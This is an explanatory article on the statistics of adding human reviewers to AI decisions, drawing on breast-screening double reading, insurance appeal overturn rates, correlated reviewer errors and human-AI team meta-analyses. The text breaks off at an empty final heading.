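# How much another human reviewer reduces errors in AI decisions

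## What is an extra reviewer, and how is its effect measured?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or suggest decisions often have a person check the output, and after a serious mistake they may add a second person to check the first person's work. Hospitals, insurers, courts, social media platforms and software companies all do this in some form. An extra reviewer is one more person who examines a decision, before or after it takes effect. That person may catch errors or introduce new ones, and the check always takes time.

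*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of a hospital that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. An AI tool highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician then looks at the image and decides, under time pressure, what to do for the patient. A senior radiologist audits the decisions. If the tool highlights a harmless bright spot, the first doctor may dismiss the flag and spare the patient an unnecessary procedure. If the first doctor accepts it, the senior radiologist may still notice the mistake, though perhaps after treatment has begun. The senior radiologist could also reverse a correct dismissal.

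A false alarm is a flag where there is no problem, and a miss is a real problem that goes unflagged. One scan can contain both. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) shows a mammogram (a breast X-ray) on which the AI marked a harmless area in the right breast and missed a cancer in the left. A radiologist, reading the scan after the AI, found the cancer. In breast-screening terms this radiologist was the "second reader", although no other human had looked at the scan before.

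### Which reviewer is the extra one?

"Adding a reviewer" can therefore mean having a human check an AI that previously worked alone, or adding a second human to an AI that one human already checks, and the effect is measured against whichever arrangement came before. Much of the available evidence is about adding a second human where no AI is involved, because European screening programmes had two people read each mammogram long before AI could read them.

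| Added reviewer | Who decides without that person | Who decides with that person |
|---|---|---|
| First human over an AI | AI alone | AI and one person |
| Second human over an AI and a human | AI and one person | AI and two people |
| Second human, no AI | One person | Two people |

A result from one row may not apply to another, because a person checking a weak AI has many errors to find, while a person checking a careful colleague may have only a few hard ones left.

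### How organisations arrange the check

In parallel review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's verdicts. In sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats both as forms of the "four-eyes principle". It recommends sequential review when there is time to deliberate, and parallel review for faster, safety-critical work such as air traffic control or medical diagnosis.

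In blinded review, the reviewer cannot see the earlier verdict. Parallel review is always blinded, but sequential review may not be. In breast screening, both blinded and unblinded review count as double reading. The software used in English breast screening can hide the first reader's opinion, but staff choose whether to switch this on. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that the second reader worked blind for 34.2% of 1,119,191 women. In the Scottish service studied in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), the second reader starts blind and may then choose to see the first reader's opinion.

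Arbitration is a further decision, by a third person or a group discussion, that settles a disagreement between reviewers. Of the 46 English centres in the trial from which Cooper and colleagues drew their data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group consensus. The rule for settling disagreements can determine whether an extra reviewer raises or lowers the number of cases flagged. If a clinic recalls every woman whom either reader flags, a second reader can only add recalls. With arbitration, the number can fall. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women at their first screening and the second reader 8.86%, but the clinics recalled 7.52% after arbitration.

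Appeals and audits usually come after the decision has taken effect. In an appeal, the person affected, or someone acting for them, asks for a review, so the cases reviewed are those people complain about. In an audit, the organisation chooses the cases, often by taking a sample because it doesn't have time to check them all. The EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by the time of the audit, and that people outside the sample get no correction. Unlike appeals, however, a random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate across all cases.

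### Counting the errors that remain

The basic measure of an extra reviewer's effect is the marginal error reduction, which is the errors that remain without the reviewer minus those that remain with the reviewer. It depends on the correction rate, which is the share of wrong earlier decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the harm rate, which is the share of right earlier decisions that the reviewer makes wrong.

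Reports of "errors caught" cover only the correction rate, so they can hide an overall increase in errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, a correction rate of 60%. The reviewer also reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions, a harm rate of 4%. That leaves 20 old errors and 38 new ones, and the total of 58 is eight more than before the review. To break even, the reviewer would need a harm rate of about 3.2% (30 out of 950). That threshold falls as the AI's original errors become rarer.

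The experiment by Sossavi and colleagues provides real readings for the same calculation. In 1,760 double readings, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings but wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 right ones. This reduced the total number of errors by 145, from 446 to 301. False alarms fell from 394 to 256, but misses fell only from 52 to 45, because the second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked. These counts pool scans that an AI read first with scans that a radiologist read first, so they mix the effect of adding a first human to an AI with the effect of adding a second human when there is no AI. They also contain more first-reader errors than you would expect from the paper's separate accuracy figures, so they are better as an illustration than as an estimate.

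Misses and false alarms are better reported separately, because any single total contains a judgement about how many false alarms one miss is worth. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read blind, with no AI. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women, which led to 82 more diagnoses and, by subtraction, about 530 more false alarms. If both kinds of error count equally, the second reader increased total errors by almost 450. Few doctors would call that a failure on those grounds alone, since a missed cancer usually does more damage than an unnecessary follow-up appointment.

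Consistent with this arithmetic, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that including a human does not ensure better outcomes and is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harmful ones. It says reviewers often lack the time, information or authority to overrule a system, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Under either definition, having a reviewer in place does not show that oversight is effective.

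### Comparing decisions with and without the reviewer

A single decision cannot take effect both with and without a reviewer, so every estimate of a reviewer's effect depends on a comparison. It also depends on knowing the right answer independently of the reviewers. Sossavi and colleagues, for example, used tissue tests to confirm cancers and two years of normal follow-up to confirm their absence.

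A randomised trial assigns cases to review arrangements by chance, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. It also captures changes in behaviour, because people in each group work under the real arrangement. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Cancers detected between screening rounds, a common measure of misses, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference was about 11 cancers between groups of about 53,000 women each, which gives an idea of how large a trial must be when errors are rare. A trial also measures only the difference between the arrangements it compares. In this trial's AI group, a risk score determined whether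 one or two radiologists read each scan, so the result does not isolate the effect of adding a second radiologist.

Paired designs need far fewer cases. Every reviewer judges the same cases, so no reviewer can do better by getting easier ones. *iMRMC Software to do Multi-reader Multi-case Statistical Analysis of Reader Studies*, the documentation for a statistics package, describes the strict form, a "fully crossed" study, in which every reader reads every case under every condition. Routine double reading also produces paired data, because the records include both verdicts and researchers can work out what would have happened with only the first.

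They cannot work out how the first reader would have behaved alone, because that reader knew a colleague would look too. Without a backup, the same person might have spent longer on each scan or flagged more of the doubtful ones, particularly if people put in less effort when they share a task (social loafing). Ignoring the second verdict in the data therefore may not show how a single reader would perform in the clinic. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the comparison in an earlier English analysis as one with "hypothetical" single reading.

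Some studies combine the two designs. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomised 31,057 women to double reading, to single reading with software that marks suspicious areas, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. About 14 in every 15 women therefore had both, and the main result came from matched readings of the same scans. That result has the limits of a paired comparison, even though the trial was randomised.

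Another weakness of laboratory studies is that readers know their decisions won't affect a patient. The five radiologists in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of test cases when they had no limit, compared with a benchmark of about 10% for first screenings in Australian practice. The researchers suggest that the readers may have felt free to recall more cases because there would be no consequences, or may have expected an unusual number of abnormalities. Test sets often do contain many more abnormalities than ordinary screening. In the Sossavi experiment, 85 of the 220 women had cancer. Researchers can reweight their results to a realistic cancer rate, as Sossavi and colleagues did, but reweighting does not correct for any effect of the readers' expectations on their decisions.

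Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to make, but they are the hardest to interpret because several things can change at once. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review article, reports that after Danish screening adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. The amount of human reading changed along with the AI, and the staff, the equipment or the women who attended may have changed too, so these figures cannot show how much any one reviewer contributed.

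Comparing different workplaces over the same period has a similar problem. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers who worked blind recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women than those who could see the first reader's verdict. But first readers at the same screenings also recalled 0.26 points fewer, even though they never had an earlier verdict to see. More than half of the apparent effect may therefore reflect differences between centres.

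### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Good comparisons are expensive, so organisations often publish cheaper measures, such as how often reviewers agree. Agreement rates are ambiguous. De Vries and colleagues point out that high agreement may mean the second reader adds little, while low agreement raises doubts about the readers' ability or training. Across 83,265 Scottish examinations, they found no significant link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers the pair detected.

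The overturn rate, the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that a later reviewer reverses, influences public debate even more. American health insurance shows the difficulty with this measure. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which is approval before they will pay for care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

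Appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals (11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those were overturned). Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so the overturn rate does not mean that four in five refusals were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, but the overturn rate does not measure how much stronger.

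An appeal can also wrongly uphold or wrongly overturn a refusal. KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable given the documents available. Patients also have no reason to appeal an approval, so any mistakes among the 48.7 million full approvals are not counted in the figure.

This distinction matters in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that the insurer refused care based on nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient needs after a hospital stay, while knowing that it had a "90% error rate". They base that figure on an allegation that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. They also put the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2%, citing a study of a different insurance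 market. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two in every thousand refusals, so the algorithm's real error rate could be high or low. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

Overturn rates also vary with the rules of appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. One possible reason is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, which is not automatic in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the possibility of outside review leads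 insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully. If so, the same set of refusals, with the same number of mistakes, would be overturned more often in Medicare Advantage than in the other two markets.

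## How much should a second reviewer help in theory?

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the real problems in a set of cases. A second reviewer of the same ability, working completely independently, should catch 70% of the 30% that got past the first, which brings the total to 91%. A third would bring it to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these figures as the theoretical gain from having several people repeat the same check. In general, if each of n reviewers catches a share p of the problems, the share that at least one of them catches is

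1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because a problem escapes only if all n reviewers miss it.

The first reviewer adds 70 percentage points to the share of problems caught, the second 21 and the third 6.3. If the reviewers all cost the same, a problem caught by the third costs about 11 times as much as one caught by the first.

The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally good, that one flag is enough to get a problem fixed, and that nobody puts in less effort because others are checking. It also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, so a problem one person has missed is no harder than average for the next. Cymek notes that misses are rarely independent when people repeat each other's checks.

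### When reviewers miss the same problems

Error correlation, written r, measures how much two reviewers tend to fail on the same cases. For misses, it is the ordinary correlation coefficient between whether the first reviewer missed the problem and whether the second did, across all cases that contain a problem. If each reviewer catches a share p of the problems, the chance that both miss one is (1 − p)² + rp(1 − p). Dividing this by the first reviewer's miss rate, 1 − p, shows that the second reviewer catches a share p(1 − r) of the problems the first one misses.

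With p at 70% and r at 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 35% of what the first missed. Misses fall from 30% to 19.5%, rather than to the 9% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. Each further 0.1 of correlation leaves another 2.1% of the problems undetected, and at r = 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. This calculation still assumes that the reviewers have equal ability, that their effort doesn't change and that one flag is enough. In the Dutch screening records, a second radiologist added 82 cancers to the first one's 616. If their errors were independent, each radiologist would have to catch about 87% of cancers. A lower detection rate would imply a positive correlation.

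People who have never met can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder for everyone. Software engineers studied this problem in systems that run several separately written programs as backups for one another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that Eckhardt and Lee used a probability model to show that the programs cannot fail independently if some inputs are more likely than others to cause a failure.

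The same reasoning applies to reviewers. If half the problems are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%, the average is still 70%. Two reviewers with no contact would both miss 15.25% of the problems, as if their error correlation were about 0.3. Three would all miss 8.3%, about three times the 2.7% that the simple formula predicts. Almost every problem that gets past two reviewers is hard, so a third with the same strengths and weaknesses would catch only about 45% of them.

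A different kind of reviewer may do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and finds that programs developed by different methods are less likely to fail together. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result for expert advice from earlier work by Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than adding those with the best individual records.

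Experts often agree because they have seen the same data, had the same training and used the same statistical aids. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much this reduces the value of consulting more of them. In their model, experts estimate a quantity such as next year's sales, and their errors are correlated. Broomell and Budescu give the result for J equally accurate experts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another. Together they are worth

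J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two. At 0.8 the limit is 1.25. Clemen and Winkler paid particular attention to errors that follow a normal distribution, which they considered a reasonable approximation in many settings, and they described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

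Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts' opinions, which would make two doctors worth only about 1.1 independent ones. But the formula needs the correlation between the experts' errors, which may be much lower, because opinions can also correlate when both experts are right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) directly measured errors in AI judges rather than people. Nine language models labelled the same 1,000 or so items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

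### How a shared AI output can raise the correlation

If both reviewers see the same AI output, its mistakes can mislead both of them. An AI that overlooks a tumour may draw two radiologists' attention away from the same part of the scan. These shared errors can make the pair less accurate, even if the AI makes each reviewer more accurate individually.

Suppose again that two people each miss 30% of problems unaided and that their errors are independent, so together they miss 9%. Now give them both an AI that flags 80% of the problems. Each person misses only 10% of the problems the AI flags, but 70% of those it does not. Individually, they now miss 22% instead of 30%, but together they miss 10.6% instead of 9%, because both of them overlook almost half of the problems the AI did not flag. The correlation between their errors has risen from zero to about 0.34. These rates are invented, and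 with a better AI, or reviewers who rely on it less, the pair could miss fewer problems than they would unaided.

Experiments support parts of this theory. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American doctors read 750 ultrasound images with and without the same AI. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the AI. With the AI, agreement between the doctors rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of that rise may be good, since the share of abnormalities they found also rose, from 54.2% to 88.5%. But when the AI missed an abnormality, the doctors missed it too 70% of the time. They would have missed some of these anyway, since they missed 45.8% of all abnormalities without the AI.

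A wrong AI suggestion can affect a reviewer more than no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. If two of them received the same wrong suggestion and otherwise erred independently, both would be wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 3% if the suggestion were right.

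Agreement between reviewers and an AI may give false reassurance when their judgments are not independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own even when the two overlap. It finds that, under some conditions, an informative AI makes their decisions worse. A second reviewer could make the same mistake by counting the AI and the first reviewer as two independent votes when the first reviewer had mostly followed the AI.

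In simulations based on experimental data, *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021) found that groups of people with AI advice were "far less effective" than groups without it, even though the advice helped individuals. Personalising the advice, so that different people received different help, reduced the problem.

### How the decision rule trades misses against false alarms

So far, a case has counted as flagged if at least one reviewer flags it. This rule catches the most problems, but it also includes every reviewer's false alarms. To compare it with other rules, suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which 500 contain a real problem. Each reviewer catches 70% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the clean cases, and their errors are independent on both problem and clean cases.

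| Rule | Misses (of 500 problems) | False alarms (of 9,500 clean cases) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 (30%) | 950 (10%) |
| Two reviewers, either may flag | 45 (9%) | 1,805 (19%) |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to flag | 255 (51%) | 95 (1%) |
| Majority of three | 108 (21.6%) | 266 (2.8%) |
| Two reviewers, with an equally good arbitrator | 108 (21.6%) | 266 (2.8%) |
| Two reviewers, with a better arbitrator | 66 (13.2%) | about 180 (1.9%) |

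A second reviewer can therefore increase misses by 70% or cut them by 70%, depending only on the rule for combining the two reviewers' decisions. If each reviewer flags a given kind of case with probability p, the pair flags it with probability p(2 − p) when either can flag it alone and p² when both must agree. A majority of three reviewers flags it with probability p²(3 − 2p). The same formulas give the false alarm rate if p is the probability that a reviewer flags a clean case.

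Arbitration by an equally good third reviewer gives the same result as a majority vote, because a third vote only matters when the first two differ. But arbitration needs the third reviewer in only 1,920 of the 10,000 cases. The better arbitrator in the table catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. Both calculations assume that the arbitrator judges independently and does as well on disputed cases as on ordinary ones. That is optimistic, since disputed cases are probably harder than average.

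Correlated errors move both two-person rules toward the results of a single reviewer, in the same proportion. At a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error, each rule's error rates are halfway between those in the table and a single reviewer's. Misses are then 19.5% and false alarms 14.5% if either reviewer may flag, compared with 40.5% and 5.5% if both must agree.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied the same choice in how companies select projects. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. In a hierarchy, it goes ahead only if two bureaus in a row accept it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. They point out that the two systems treat a project differently only when its reviews are mixed, so the choice depends on whether those projects are worth having.

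In the example above, the two reviewers disagree on 210 real problems and 1,710 clean cases. Flagging every disputed case would create about eight false alarms for each miss it prevented, so it would make sense only if a miss did more than about eight times as much damage as a false alarm. If an organisation can pay for an equally good arbitrator, that threshold rises to about 24 times, because the arbitrator would already catch many of the problems.

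The two rules are easy to confuse when reviewers are approving something rather than flagging it. If a company requires two approvals before it releases a product, either reviewer can stop the release, so the rule for catching problems is "either may flag". Sah and Stiglitz likewise point out that a hierarchy in which both must accept is equivalent to a system in which either has a veto.

Reviewers may also change their standards when the rule changes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, people who set their standards to maximise profit are stricter about accepting projects when one acceptance is enough than when someone else must also agree. Similar strictness can make sense for flagging when either reviewer may flag a case. Suppose each reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag, and now catches 56% of problems with a 5% false-alarm rate. Together they catch about 81% of problems and wrongly flag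 9.75% of clean cases, which is better on both measures than the original single reviewer.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, whose best size depends on how the gains from further evaluation compare with its cost. An AI can lower that cost by replacing one of the members. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m and all errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)m.

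If two people and an AI are each right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 89.6%. Raising the AI's accuracy to 95% brings the combined figure to 94.4%, slightly below the AI alone. The two people stop helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, and correlated errors can lower that threshold. In six real datasets, including ones on skin cancer and faked videos, two people and an AI beat a majority of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but the AI alone was more accurate than either group every time.

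### When the reviewer has the final say

Many organisations do not combine votes at all. One reviewer sees the earlier decision and can keep or replace it. If the earlier error rate is e, the reviewer's correction rate is c and the harm rate is h, the new error rate is

e − ec + (1 − e)h

The reviewer lowers the error rate by ec and raises it by (1 − e)h. This follows from arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions, where every reversal either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewer's errors need not be independent of the earlier ones, because c and h already reflect any overlap. The calculation counts all errors equally, and using it to predict future results assumes that c and h stay the same.

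Take an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but spoils 3% of its right answers. The reviewer removes 2.5 percentage points of error and adds 2.85, so the error rate rises to 5.35%. The reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate equals h / (c + h), which is about 5.7% here. Above that, the reviewer helps. Below it, the same person doing the same work makes things worse:

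| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 5.35% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 3.5% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Even if the AI were perfect, 3% of the reviewed decisions would still be wrong. In practice, c may also fall as the AI improves, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtler. Cymek describes a "low-prevalence effect", in which people searching for something rare become more likely to miss it.

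*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same break-even rule for language models that revise earlier answers. At 75% accuracy, revision helps only if the correction rate is more than three times the harm rate. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate, so even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower accuracy if they also made more than about 5.3% of the right answers wrong.

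*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) includes two results, both for language models checking their own answers, that show how much the effect of review depends on initial accuracy. One model initially got 89% of its reading-comprehension questions right. It then corrected 35% of its errors but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. A smaller model initially got only 17% of its arithmetic problems right. It also corrected 35% of its errors, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Human reviewers will have different rates, but the same calculation applies to them.

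A harm rate of several per cent is plausible for people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-breaking arrangement described above with one in which people saw an AI's advice and then made the final decision. Across ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. The paper's rounded averages imply that people with the final say corrected about 45% of the AI's errors but spoiled about 18% of its right answers, which would raise the error rate from 23% to about 26%. They also imply that the tie-breaker corrected only about 27% of the errors but spoiled only about 8% of the right answers, so it was more accurate overall, with an error rate close to 23%.

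A reviewer who can only object may do less harm, because the original decision-maker can ignore a bad objection. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested this with language models. When a model reviewed its own work, it detected more errors than any other reviewer in the study, but it also rejected 18 correct answers (35% of them), and accuracy did not improve significantly. Fifteen of those 18 answers survived because the revising model gave the same answer again. If the revising model had changed its answer after every false rejection, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

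Adding more reviewers with the final say does not remove the problem. With a correction rate (c) of 50% and a harm rate (h) of 3%, an initial error rate of 20% falls to 12.4% after one review, 8.8% after two and 7.1% after three. Further reviews never bring it below the break-even rate of 5.7%. If the error rate starts below 5.7%, it rises towards that level with each review. These figures assume that every reviewer has the same correction and harm rates on the cases they receive. That is probably too generous to later reviewers, who face the errors their colleagues missed.

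The break-even point changes if some errors matter more than others. In the 5% example, the review is worthwhile if the errors it removes are, on average, at least about 14% more harmful than the ones it adds. A hospital would easily meet that condition if its reviewers mostly catch missed cancers and mostly add unnecessary follow-up appointments.

### How much loafing would cancel the gain?

The calculations so far assume that each of the two reviewers works as hard as one person would alone. If each makes less effort because they expect the other to catch problems, p falls. Two independent reviewers who each catch a share x of problems catch 1 − (1 − x)² between them. Each reviewer's detection rate would have to fall by more than a third, from 70% to about 45% (1 − √0.3), before the pair caught no more than one fully attentive person. In Cymek's experiments, teams of two still found more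 targets than people working alone.

The margin is smaller when the reviewers' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain disappears if each reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to about 58%. The margin is also proportionally smaller for better reviewers. Two independent reviewers who would each catch 90% of errors alone lose the gain if each drops to 68%, a fall of about a quarter.

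These thresholds assume that a flag from either reviewer is enough, that both reviewers become less careful to the same degree, and that only missed errors matter. If only the second reviewer becomes less careful, the pair still catches at least as many errors as the first would alone. The gain can disappear only if the first reviewer also becomes less careful or the second catches nothing new.

A reviewer's detection rate may be lower because the reviewer is loafing or because they have adopted a stricter standard for flagging, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model. False alarms can fall either way, so they do not distinguish between the two explanations. Direct measures of effort, such as time spent on each case and how much of an image the reviewer inspects, are better evidence of loafing.

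## Does the first human reviewer improve on the AI alone?

How much a second reviewer can reduce errors depends on how well the first is doing. Most studies of AI assistance compare people with and without an AI, and those with one usually do better. Fewer compare an AI alone with an AI that a person checks, and their results are less encouraging.

### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people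 alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The second figure doesn't quite measure the effect of adding a person to an AI, because sometimes the person was the better of the two. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both, outperforming the person by 0.46 standard deviations. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so most resembled an ordinary human check.

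Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was wrong 27% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were wrong about 45% of the time alone and 31% of the time with the AI. On the birds, they were wrong 19% of the time alone and 10% of the time with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, although they did not test this directly.

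The combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. It did 0.19 standard deviations better on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, but that estimate comes from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Checking an AI's verdict is a decision task, so the first figure is the relevant one here.

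Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

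That last figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces it to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. Newer models have therefore not removed the disadvantage, but its size is uncertain and varies greatly between experiments. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but a reviewer who rechecks the whole decision does not divide the work this way.

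### Reviewers who see only what the AI saw

One explanation for these mixed results is that review helps when the reviewer has information or skill that the AI lacks. Without either, the reviewer has no reliable way to tell which of the AI's answers need changing.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested reviewers who had no information beyond what the AI had. Its 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to receive recommendations from the model or from an earlier participant, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendations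 unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

When people were allowed to adjust the recommendations, they chose the model 73% of the time instead of 66%, but the average error also rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. That increase is small, and it covers recommendations from both sources. The researchers had selected these recommendations to be almost identical.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them. However, they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts, perhaps because the facts that misled the model also misled them. For example, someone who sees only a student's profile can't tell that the student did far better than it suggests. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so someone with experience of school admissions might have done better.

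The results from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, are harder to reconcile with this explanation. An algorithm set interest rates, and the platform randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person, even when their applications did not require it. The random selection matters because reviewers usually receive the most doubtful cases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the review from the difficulty of the cases. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used loan data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles.

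Verified borrowers were charged higher rates, and the reviewers' changes helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rates. Higher rates could themselves cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, so the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate the effect of the rates from the borrowers' risk. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly identified risks that the algorithm had missed.

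Woo and colleagues believe the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm but interpreted it differently, which would mean their advantage was skill. But if verification included checking documents such as payslips, the reviewers may also have learned something that was not in the credit profiles. Both possibilities fit the explanation, so this is a weak test of it.

The result also does not show that the final rates were better than the algorithm's. Woo and colleagues think reviewers raised some rates out of caution, for example because they were unsure about the algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer could correctly identify the riskier borrowers and still raise their rates too much, or also raise the rates of safe borrowers. The study is good evidence that human review can add useful information, but it does not provide a correction rate or a harm rate.

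Another lending experiment did find that people working with an algorithm outperformed either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Loan evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to overrule, particularly when the factors seemed to contradict each other. Review reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, although evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

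The extra information in this case was about the algorithm's reasoning, not the borrower. It may have helped by exposing contradictions that people could recognise. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, explanations made no significant difference on average.

### Reviewers who know something extra

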